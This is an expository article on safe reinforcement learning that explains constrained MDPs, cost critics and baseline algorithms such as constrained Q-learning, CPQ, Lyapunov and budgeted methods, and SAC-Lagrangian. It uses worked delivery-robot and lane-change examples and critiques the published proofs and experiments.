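# Constrained Q-learning and cost critics as baselines in safe reinforcement learning

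## Constrained problems, cost critics and the algorithms that use them

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward while keeping some measure of harm low. The agent is a program that controls a robot, a car or a simulated body. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures collisions, speeding or other outcomes the designer wants to reduce. Many algorithms estimate both future reward and future cost, and use the cost estimate to keep the cost within a limit. Researchers usually compare new methods with some of these algorithms. When the agent must learn only from recorded data, the comparison often includes Constraints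 Penalized Q-learning (CPQ).

A limit on cost states a safety requirement directly. It also suits most safety requirements, because beyond some point, reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, without a separate cost signal. But Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

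### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced CPQ, state the goal as

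$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le l,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $l$ the cost limit. Other papers write the limit as $d$ or $\kappa$. They also differ on the discount: Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add up the plain, undiscounted cost of an episode of fixed maximum length. An algorithm may therefore train against one sum while the benchmark scores it on the other.

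A critic is a learned estimate of one of these sums from a given point onwards. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Both learn by backups. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm moves its old estimate towards the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted estimate at $s'$.

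$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Actor-critic algorithms use this form. They train a separate policy, the actor, to favor actions with high estimated value, and the critic averages over the actions that this policy would take next. Q-learning has no actor, and its backup replaces the average with a maximum, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',a')$, so the estimate is for an agent that always picks the next action with the highest estimated value. The maximum is easy to compute over five possible actions but harder to compute over a continuous range of motor torques, so robot-control papers mostly use actors.

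*Safety Modulation* (2025) backs up the cost of the policy's own next action instead of the maximum cost over actions, because the agent does not choose its actions to maximize cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage as $Q_c(s,a)$ minus the average cost of following the policy from $s$. A positive value means the action has a higher cost than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

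### Two routes, worked by hand

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. A corridor leads to its destination in two steps. The first step has no reward or cost, and the second has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, the cost arising because the robot brushes past people. A detour takes three steps, with the same reward of 10 on the last step and no cost.

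Working backwards, the robot's last step in the corridor has $Q_r = 10$ and $Q_c = 2$. One backup carries these values to the junction:

$$Q_r(\text{corridor}) = 0 + 0.9\times 10 = 9, \qquad Q_c(\text{corridor}) = 0 + 0.9\times 2 = 1.8.$$

The detour needs two backups, so $Q_r(\text{detour}) = 0.9\times 0.9\times 10 = 8.1$, and $Q_c(\text{detour}) = 0$. An agent that maximizes only reward takes the corridor, but the corridor's cost exceeds a limit of 1.

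Inside the corridor, the robot could also let people pass first, at no cost and with the same reward. If its policy does this half the time, the corridor's cost at the junction drops to $0.9\times(0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times 0) = 0.9$. The cost of an early action depends on what the policy does later, so the cost critic must be updated as the policy changes. The rest of the example leaves this option out.

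### Online, off-policy and offline learning

In the online setting, the agent collects new data by acting in its environment during training. Some online algorithms are on-policy, so they learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Off-policy algorithms can also learn about one policy from data that other policies collected, such as a stored record of the agent's earlier attempts. Offline algorithms learn from a fixed dataset of states, actions, next states, rewards and costs, and never act in the environment themselves. This makes them attractive for tasks such as driving, where trial and error would mean crashes, though the dataset may well include unsafe attempts by others.

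A backup needs the value of the policy's next action $a'$ in state $s'$, but the dataset may contain no example of that action there, in which case the action is called out-of-distribution. The critic, a neural network, still extrapolates a value for it, which may be badly wrong. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values, and so towards those the critic overestimates. As Xu and colleagues point out, an online agent would try the action, see the real outcome and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. For a cost critic, the dangerous error is underestimation. If no robot in the data ever took the detour at full speed, the critic may estimate a cost near zero for doing so, and nothing in training will correct it. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, or deliberately assign bad values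 to actions outside it.

### Three things that "safe" can mean

Most of the literature calls a policy safe if its expected total cost stays under the limit. This is often called a soft constraint, because single trips may exceed the limit as long as the average does not. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost of this kind. In the robot example, with $l = 1$, the best policy under this definition takes the corridor with probability $5/9$ on each trip. Its expected cost is $1.8 \times 5/9 = 1$, exactly at the limit, and the expected reward rises from 8.1 to 8.6. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A car that meets this constraint only on average can still run out of charge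 on some trips.

Stricter versions bound the probability that the total exceeds the limit, or require that it never does. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the never-exceed version as a limit that holds with probability 1, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training.

A different definition caps the predicted cost at every state, so an action is acceptable only if $Q_c(s,a) \le l$. The corridor, at 1.8, now fails, and the robot always takes the detour, giving up the extra half point of reward. With an exact critic, any policy that passes this test at every state also keeps its expected discounted cost at or below $l$, so the cap is stricter than a limit on expected cost. Xu and colleagues pose their problem as a limit on expected total cost, but CPQ applies the cap at each state. This mismatch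 accounts for some of the algorithm's caution, even without estimation error. An instantaneous constraint differs from the cap because it restricts only the cost of the current step.

The third definition permits no violation at all, and the environment may end the episode at the first one. Raise the robot's limit to 2 and the corridor passes both earlier tests, but it still fails this one on every trip. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the total cost is either 0 or 1 and its expectation is simply the probability of failing. A cost critic trained on such episodes estimates the discounted probability of a future failure, and "safety critic" in the narrow sense means a critic of this kind, used to accept or reject actions. (*Safety Modulation* calls any cost critic a safety critic, and it is not alone.)

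The definitions can differ widely. In the Safety Gym experiments that Achiam reports, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is 25. A policy that touches a hazard 25 times per episode is safe by that standard but would fail every episode if episodes ended at the first contact.

One can partly translate between the definitions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to every unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to every safe one, then requires the expected total to be at most zero. Over $T+1$ undiscounted steps, the total equals the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$. The constraint therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below $\delta$, which means the probability of entering any unsafe state is also at most $\delta$. The converse does not hold, because a policy that rarely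 fails but spends many steps in unsafe states when it does can satisfy the probability bound and violate the cumulative one. Discounting slightly weakens the guarantee.

### Why errors in the cost critic do more damage

Adding 5 to both reward values at the junction gives 14 and 13.1. The corridor still looks better, so the agent behaves as before. Halving both cost values gives 0.9 and 0, which also preserves the ranking, but the corridor now passes a limit of 1 that it should fail. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward critic works as long as it preserves the order of actions, whereas a cost critic that underestimates can produce an unsafe policy. However, an algorithm that subtracts a multiple of cost from reward also depends on the size of the differences between reward values, though an adjustable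 multiplier can compensate for scaling all reward values by the same factor.

Errors in estimated cost are also more likely to be underestimates. An algorithm that picks the smallest of several noisy cost estimates tends to pick one with a negative error, and repeated backups accumulate the bias. To counter this, Guo and colleagues train several cost critics and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of their spread. Xu and colleagues use the smaller of two reward critics' estimates to avoid optimism, but deliberately do not do this for cost, where the smaller estimate would be the optimistic one. Overestimating cost is also a problem, because if the detour's estimated cost rose above 1 too, the robot would have no permitted route left.

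### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an existing algorithm that researchers run alongside a new one for comparison. Achiam advises choosing the strongest algorithm available, tuning it for as long as the new method, and repeating every run with at least three random seeds. Comparison is harder in safe reinforcement learning because each policy is scored on both reward and cost. His rule for Safety Gym ranks every policy that exceeds the cost limit below every policy that stays within it, and compares rewards only among policies within the limit. Baselines that ignore cost are also useful because they show whether the limit forbids anything a reward-seeking agent would do.

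Achiam's thesis also shows that a baseline's ranking can change between experiments. In early experiments, his algorithm Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which has a theoretical bound on violations, kept to the cost limit better than a baseline that adjusted a penalty on cost. Across 18 Safety Gym environments, the order reversed. CPO overshot the limit by 59% as much as PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, while PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost overshot it by less than 3% as much. Achiam suspects that approximation errors hurt CPO in harder environments. The Safety Gym version of CPO also lacked a learned failure predictor that the earlier version had used, so results reported under the same name may come from different algorithms.

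### Where the cost estimate enters

The algorithms differ mainly in where cost affects learning or behaviour. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) restricts the maximum in the Q-learning backup to safe actions, and *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) similarly takes its maximum over a feasible set. Lagrangian methods include cost in the objective, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses an estimated probability of failure to guide which actions the agent executes. CPQ and the more recent, related *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) change the future reward that unsafe actions contribute to the backup.

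| Where cost enters | What the algorithm does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The backup's choice of action | Takes the maximum over safe next actions only | Constrained Q-learning of Kalweit and colleagues; *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* |
| The objective | Subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward | PPO-Lagrangian in the experiments of Achiam; the offline BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues |
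| The action sent to the environment | Screens proposed actions before the agent executes them | *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* |
| The value passed back | Lowers or removes the future reward of unsafe actions | CPQ of Xu and colleagues; *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* |

The rows classify algorithms by their main mechanism, but some algorithms fit more than one row. CPQ applies its cost test again when it updates the policy, and Kalweit and colleagues restrict the agent to safe actions both in the backup and at execution.

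"Constrained Q-learning" properly refers to the 2020 method of Kalweit and colleagues, which handles discrete actions such as lane changes. People also use the name loosely for CPQ, an offline algorithm for continuous control. CPQ is not strictly Q-learning, since it trains an actor and uses the actor's actions in its backups. Guo and colleagues mistakenly expand the abbreviation as "Conservative Policy Q-Learning".

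The abbreviation CQL usually means Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated reward of actions outside the data and has no safety constraint. Kalweit and colleagues, however, use CQL for their own method, Constrained Q-learning. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains its safety critic "through CQL", meaning the conservative kind. A column headed CQL in a results table may therefore report an algorithm trained without the cost, and only the citation shows which method was used.

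## Forbidding unsafe actions inside the Q-update

Constrained Q-learning backs up the values of safe next actions only, so forbidden actions don't affect the values of earlier steps. Kalweit and colleagues designed the method for rules that a car must obey at every step. It suits such rules well, but a limit on expected total cost is harder to enforce this way.

### The maximum over safe actions

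Each constraint $k$ has a signal $c_k(s,a)$ and a threshold $\beta_k$. The safe set contains the actions that meet every threshold:

$$S(s)=\{a : c_k(s,a)\le\beta_k \ \text{for every } k\}.$$

After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm updates

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_r(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'\in S(s')}Q_r(s',a')\Big),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. When the agent acts, it takes the action in $S(s)$ with the highest $Q_r$. Constrained DQN is the same algorithm with a neural network for $Q_r$, built on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the standard form of deep Q-learning.

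A simpler alternative is to train without the constraints and remove unsafe actions only when the agent acts. Kalweit and colleagues call this Safe Policy Extraction. Both methods keep the agent inside the safe set, but they can lead to different policies, as in a small example from the paper. The agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path is safe and ends with a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. There are no other rewards, and discounting can be ignored.

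- Ordinary Q-learning values the fork at $\max(3,1)=3$. The agent goes up, passes through the unsafe state and earns 3.
- Masking after training uses the same values, so the agent still goes up. At the fork, the mask removes the unsafe branch and leaves a reward of 1. The lower path is no longer available.
- Constrained Q-learning values the fork at 1, because only the safe branch enters the maximum. The agent takes the lower path and earns 2.

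Masking fails because the values at the first choice include a reward that the agent will never be allowed to collect.

The method needs a safe set before it can learn. A planner can supply one for lane changes, but some machines only reject a forbidden command and stay where they are. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, explain why ordinary Q-learning learns little from such rejections. A rejected action has zero reward and leaves the state unchanged, so its backup is $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in that state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the forbidden action is valued only 1% below the best one. In a maze where the machine accepted 3 of 15 actions in any given room, DQN found the exit only 20% of the time.

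Seurin and colleagues train a classifier to predict which actions are valid, and push the values of forbidden actions below those of valid ones. They prefer this to deleting actions because deleting a valid action by mistake can damage the policy irreversibly. Constrained Q-learning deletes actions, so if its safe set wrongly excludes one, the agent never takes that action again and collects no evidence of the mistake.

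### Limits over the next few steps

Some rules cover more than one step, such as a limit of two lane changes in 10 seconds. For these, Kalweit and colleagues estimate the cost over the next $H$ steps only. Let $j$ be 1 if the car changes lanes in the current step and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the learning rate, the updates are

$$\mathcal{J}_1(s,a)\leftarrow j,\qquad \mathcal{J}_h(s,a)\leftarrow j+\mathcal{J}_{h-1}(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'\in S(s')}Q_r(s',a').$$

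The two-step estimate uses the one-step estimate at the next state, the three-step estimate uses the two-step one, and so on up to $H$. A lane change is safe if $\mathcal{J}_H(s,a)$ is at or below the limit. A sum of $H$ terms is finite without discounting, so the limit is a count of lane changes. With a discounted cost critic, a designer would have to choose a discount factor that roughly covers 10 seconds and convert "two lane changes" into a discounted total.

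Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Learn from Risk* that no fixed horizon is safe in practice, because an action can cause a violation long afterwards. Their driving algorithm, SafeDQN, estimates discounted cost without a cut-off and weighs it against reward with a multiplier. The weakness would matter a good deal if someone used a 10-second estimate to prevent crashes, but it matters less in the experiments of Kalweit and colleagues, who use the truncated estimate only for passenger comfort and rely on a planner to avoid collisions.

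### Two gaps in the convergence proof

Kalweit and colleagues present a proof that Constrained Policy Iteration, an idealized version of their method, converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints. This idealized version uses known transition probabilities and alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it.

In each round, an action counts as safe if taking it and then following the *current* policy leads to no violation within $H$ steps. The new policy takes the safe action with the highest value. According to the proof, this never lowers the policy's value, so the process must end at the optimum, as ordinary policy iteration does.

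This argument holds only if the current policy's own action qualifies. Otherwise, the best qualifying action may have a lower value, or no action may qualify. Suppose that in each of two states, B and C, the agent can either leave by an unsafe exit or move to the other state. The current policy takes the exit in both, and $H=2$. Moving from B to C is harmless in itself, but the current policy then takes the unsafe exit from C, so the move does not qualify. The same holds for moving from C to B. Both safe sets are therefore empty, although moving back and forth forever would be safe. The theorem does not cover this case.

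Starting from a safe policy closes this gap for single-step rules, because any permitted step followed by a safe policy is still safe. It does not close the gap for multi-step limits. Suppose a car may change lanes at most once in two steps:

| State | Keep lane | Change lane |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 0, car moves to the second state |
| Second | Reward 2, episode ends | Reward 3, episode ends |

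The initial policy keeps its lane in the first state and would change lanes in the second, which obeys the limit from either state. Starting from the second state, one lane change is allowed and earns a reward of 3, compared with 2 for keeping the lane, so policy iteration never revises that choice. A lane change in the first state would then be followed by another, which would exceed the limit, so it is forbidden. Policy iteration stops with a reward of 1, although changing lanes in the first state and keeping the lane in the second would earn 2 within the limit.

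In ordinary policy iteration the available actions do not depend on the policy, and the proof relies on this. The second state also does not record whether the car has already changed lanes. The theorem therefore should not be relied on for multi-step limits. It also does not cover neural networks or learning from samples.

In the driving task, the planner always permits keeping the lane, so the safe set for collisions is never empty. Safety takes priority when rules conflict. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* has a more general fallback of taking the action with the lowest estimated cost when none is feasible. Its cost critic also backs up the lowest cost available at the next state, instead of the cost of the action the reward critic prefers, so the estimate describes the safest possible continuation and no longer depends on the current policy. In the example of B and C, moving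 between the states correctly counts as safe if the estimates start at zero.

Separating the reward and cost critics also removes the need for them to learn at different speeds, which an older algorithm, two-phase Q-learning, seems to require in order to converge. But the method only suits a limit of zero. With a positive limit, an action could pass the test on the assumption that the agent will be careful afterwards, and so could the next action, so the agent could use up the whole allowance repeatedly.

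### Results on small trees and highways

Kalweit and colleagues first test the method on larger versions of the two-path example. The best safe path has a reward of 2, and between 1 and 10 distracting branches have higher rewards but pass through unsafe states. The baseline is Q-learning with a reward of $-\infty$ for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to reach the best policy with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. The paper's conclusion that the method is ten times more sample-efficient refers to the ten-branch case. The comparison favours Constrained Q-learning because it is given the unsafe states from the start, whereas the penalized learner has to enter each one to identify it.

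The driving experiments use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent chooses between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, while a separate controller handles speed and distance. The reward is highest when the car drives at its desired speed. Three rules apply:

- Lane changes must pass the planner's safety check.
- The car must move right when it has a gap of at least 10 seconds ahead, both in its own lane and in the one to the right.
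- The car may change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds, which is five decision steps.

All agents learned offline from the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a random policy. This is an easy case for offline learning because random driving covers all three actions well. Each method had 10 training runs, and the test scenarios contained 20 to 80 vehicles.

Constrained DQN was the only method that obeyed all the rules at every step. It also drove fast and varied least between runs. The paper describes the other methods as having orders of magnitude more violations, but it gives the speeds and violation counts only in plots. Masking after training did worst, with the car staying in its initial lane in every run. Two other agents, one with penalties in its reward and one with penalties in its training loss, either drove slowly or often broke the comfort and keep-right rules. Neither broke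 the safety rule, because both used the planner's mask when acting.

The paper calls the agent with loss penalties Lagrangian, but its penalty weights stayed fixed during training. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each penalty method and kept the one with the fewest violations among those where the agent still changed lanes. A true Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty weights during training, so the result is weak evidence about such methods.

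A further test used HighD, a dataset of 147 hours of traffic filmed from above on German highways. It yielded about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, Constrained DQN trained on this data matched the version trained on simulated data, but the two differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

Outside evidence on restricting the backup is mixed. Schmidt and colleagues write that more complicated constrained objectives improved neither performance nor safety in their driving tasks. They tested a variant of SafeDQN that chooses the next action in the backup by a combined score of reward and cost. In a roundabout, this variant raised the return from 44 to 97 with no crashes, but on a highway its crash rate was 38%, against 18% for the standard version. These results are weak evidence against Constrained DQN, the method of Kalweit and colleagues,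 because each figure comes from four runs and the variant only penalizes risky actions in the backup, whereas Constrained DQN excludes them.

### What a deterministic greedy policy cannot do

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has a reward and cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$. The best policy within the limit sets $p=0.5$ and has an expected reward of 0.5. A deterministic policy must set $p=0$ or $p=1$, and since $p=1$ exceeds the limit, its reward is 0.

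Constrained Q-learning chooses the second action, because the first has a cost above 0.5 and is not in the safe set. Better value estimates would not help, since a greedy agent always picks a single action. Weighting cost by a multiplier does not help a greedy agent either. It always takes the first action when the multiplier is below 1 and the second when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, and the tie does not determine how often the agent should take each.

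This loss arises only when the constraint limits an average. A deterministic policy gives up nothing under a rule that must always hold, such as never entering an occupied lane. Randomness may still help an agent learn. On a simulated highway, the deterministic SafeDQN earned a reward of 107 and crashed in 18% of episodes, while a method with a random policy earned 153 and crashed in 16%. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that deterministic policies are poorly suited to these highway tasks, but they did not test this separately.

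### Spreading the unused allowance over the episode

A limit on total cost can be turned into a condition on each step with a Lyapunov function. In control theory, this is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, which engineers use to prove that the system is stable. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a function $L(s)$ as an allowance for the cost still to come. It must satisfy

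$$L(s)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)+L(s')\big]\quad\text{at every state},\qquad L(s_0)\le l,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, costs are undiscounted, and $L$ is zero once the episode ends. Each step uses part of the allowance and passes on no more than the rest. Adding up the steps, the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $l$.

To build $L$, the method starts from a baseline policy that is already safe. The baseline's expected future cost meets the condition, but using it as $L$ would rule out policies that take more risk to earn more reward. The method therefore divides the unused part of the limit over the steps of the episode. If the baseline has an expected cost of 2, the limit is 5 and an episode lasts 30 steps on average, each step receives an extra $(5-2)/30=0.1$. At every state, the new policy may exceed the baseline's expected cost by up to 0.1,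 counting both the immediate cost and the allowance needed afterwards. The new policy becomes the next baseline, and the process repeats.

In the one-choice example, the baseline always takes the zero-cost action, and the single step gets the whole cost budget of 0.5. Because the algorithm chooses action *probabilities*, the new policy can take the costly action half the time and earn a reward of 0.5, the best possible result. In the deep version, safe DQN, a small linear program at each state replaces the maximum in the backup. Separate networks estimate future reward, future cost and the number of steps remaining.

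With exact values, each new policy is safe if the last one was. Chow and colleagues guarantee an optimal policy only if the baseline is close enough to one. Checking this requires knowing how far the baseline is from an optimal policy, which is still unknown. With neural networks, safety also depends on estimation errors being small.

The experiments use a grid of 25 by 25 cells, where each obstacle the agent crosses has a cost of 1. When the algorithms were given the grid in advance, older methods that replace the limit on total cost with a stricter condition on each step stayed safe but barely improved on the cautious initial policy. The Lyapunov version of policy iteration stayed safe and achieved good returns at every obstacle density.

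When the algorithms had to learn the grid, they started from a random policy that might not be safe. Once safe DQN found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. A Lagrangian method violated the limits more often during training, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for its best multiplier. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists a 2019 successor, tested on simulated robots, that adjusts either a policy's parameters or its actions to meet the Lyapunov condition.

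### Making the remaining budget an input

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) includes the agent's current cost budget $\beta$ in the state. With each action, the agent also chooses the budget for the next step. One trained network then covers a range of budgets, so an operator can change the budget after training.

The backup uses the mixture of actions with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is within $\beta$. This mixture never needs more than two actions. If their estimated costs are $q_1\le\beta<q_2$, the agent takes the costlier one with probability

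$$p=\frac{\beta-q_1}{q_2-q_1}.$$

In the one-choice example, $p=(0.5-0)/(1-0)=0.5$, so this method also finds the best policy.

The difficulty with the budgeted backup is convergence. An ordinary Q-learning backup is a contraction, meaning that if it is applied to two different sets of estimates, it shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted backup is not a contraction and can enlarge a gap by any factor.

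For example, suppose the budget is 0.5, one action has a reward of 0 and a cost of exactly 0.5, and another has a reward of 1 and an estimated cost of 0.501. The formula gives $p=0$, so the value is 0. If the estimate falls to 0.5, the agent can always take the second action and the value jumps to 1, so an error of 0.001 in estimated cost changes the value by 1.

The algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to converge or to have a unique solution, although it did converge in the experiments. Carrara and colleagues conjecture that the backup is a contraction when reward rises with cost at a rate below $1/\gamma-1$. For $\gamma=0.9$, this limit is about 0.11 units of reward per unit of cost, which is strict.

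Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a spoken dialogue system and a driving task, comparing it with ten agents that each subtracted cost from the reward using a different fixed weight. The single budgeted model did almost as well as the whole set, and it stayed within every budget in the dialogue task. In the driving task, cost measured the share of time the car spent in the oncoming lane, and it was still about 0.1 with a budget of zero. They attribute this to the cost critic underestimating the cost.

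### Recording the cost already spent

Adding the cost accumulated so far to the state solves the lane-change problem that policy iteration could not. The second state becomes two states, so a car that has already changed lanes can keep its lane and earn 2, while a car that has not can change and earn 3. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) combines this larger state with a penalty. An episode within the cost limit keeps its full reward, but an episode that exceeds the limit has $\lambda$ times its entire cost subtracted from its reward. Ordinary Q-learning can then maximize the adjusted reward without a safe set or a linear program.

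As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the method solves the worst-case problem, in which no episode may exceed the limit. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a finite $\lambda$ is enough to meet a limit on expected cost, provided that

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{\phi^*}.$$

$\Psi^*$ is the best reward without a cost limit, and $\bar\Psi$ is the best reward when no episode may exceed the limit. $\phi^*$ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur through episodes within the limit.

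The theorem guarantees a safe policy, but that policy may earn less than the best one. In the one-choice example, $\Psi^*=1$, $\bar\Psi=0$ and $\phi^*=0.5$, so $\lambda$ must be at least 2. With $\lambda=2$, the costly action is worth $1-2=-1$, so the agent always takes the free one and earns 0, as a masked agent would. The theorem also gives no finite $\lambda$ if some policy's cost exactly equals the limit in every episode, because $\phi^*$ is then zero. This can easily happen when a car is allowed one lane change.

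In an 8-by-8 grid with pits and a cost limit of 2, two algorithms of this kind, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, met the limit after 1,000 episodes. The 2019 Lyapunov successor collected more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. Jiang and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in its estimates of future cost, whereas a record of past cost is exact. Their penalty needs tuning. Values of 1, 5 and 10 worked in the grid, but 0.001 had almost no effect. They expect suitable values to differ between environments.

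Jiang and colleagues' Safe DQN, Chow and colleagues' safe DQN, and Schmidt and colleagues' SafeDQN are different algorithms despite their similar names. Only Chow and colleagues' algorithm chooses action probabilities to meet a limit on expected cost.

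## Weighing cost against reward with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrangian method subtracts cost, weighted by a multiplier, from reward and adjusts the multiplier until the agent's average cost meets the limit. It doesn't forbid any action outright, so it doesn't need a safe set or a safe policy to start from, and it works directly with a limit on expected total cost. Many online baselines in safe reinforcement learning are of this type. They depend heavily on the cost critic because the multiplier rises or falls with the critic's estimate, which tends to be too low.

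### From a limit to a price

The problem is to maximize expected $Q_r$ while keeping expected $Q_c$ at or below $l$. The Lagrangian combines the two in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-l)\big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without bound. If the cost is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda=0$, which leaves only the reward. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

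Lagrangian methods reverse the order, so that the multiplier comes first and the policy responds to it:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-l)\big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The solution is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where no other policy raises its value and no other multiplier lowers it. In general, swapping the order of the maximization over policies and the minimization over multipliers can change the answer, but *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 proof that both orders give the same answer for CMDPs under certain assumptions.

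In the delivery robot example, the corridor has $Q_r=9$ and $Q_c=1.8$, the detour has $Q_r=8.1$ and $Q_c=0$, and the limit is 1. The inner maximum is

$$\max(9-1.8\lambda,\ 8.1)+\lambda.$$

It falls from 9 at $\lambda=0$ to a minimum of 8.6 at $\lambda=0.5$, then rises again. This minimum equals the best expected reward within the limit, as calculated earlier. At $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty for the corridor's 1.8 of cost is $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$, which cancels its extra 0.9 of reward, so the two routes tie.

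### One training cycle of SAC-Lagrangian

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. It trains a random policy and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag, adds a cost critic and a multiplier. One cycle has four steps:

1. The agent acts, stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer, and draws a random batch of past steps from the buffer.
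2. The critics learn from the batch. Both reward critics move towards $r$ plus the discounted value at the next state, using the smaller of their two estimates there and the randomness bonus. The cost critic moves towards $c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where the current policy supplies $a'$. Slowly updated copies of the networks provide the next-state estimates, which keeps the targets steady.
3. The policy moves towards actions with a high value of $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ plus the bonus.
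4. The multiplier moves by the difference between the batch's average estimated cost $\bar Q_c$ and the limit:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar Q_c-l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate.

The bonus for randomness resolves the robot's tie. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1 and the policy adapts fully to each new $\lambda$, SAC takes the corridor with odds of $\exp\big((0.9-1.8\lambda)/0.1\big)$ to 1. Starting at $\lambda=0.4$ with $\eta=0.1$, the robot takes the corridor 86% of the time at an expected cost of 1.55, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.455. In the next cycle, the share drops to 69% and the expected cost to 1.25, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.479. It settles near 0.488, where the robot takes the corridor five times in nine and its expected cost equals the limit.

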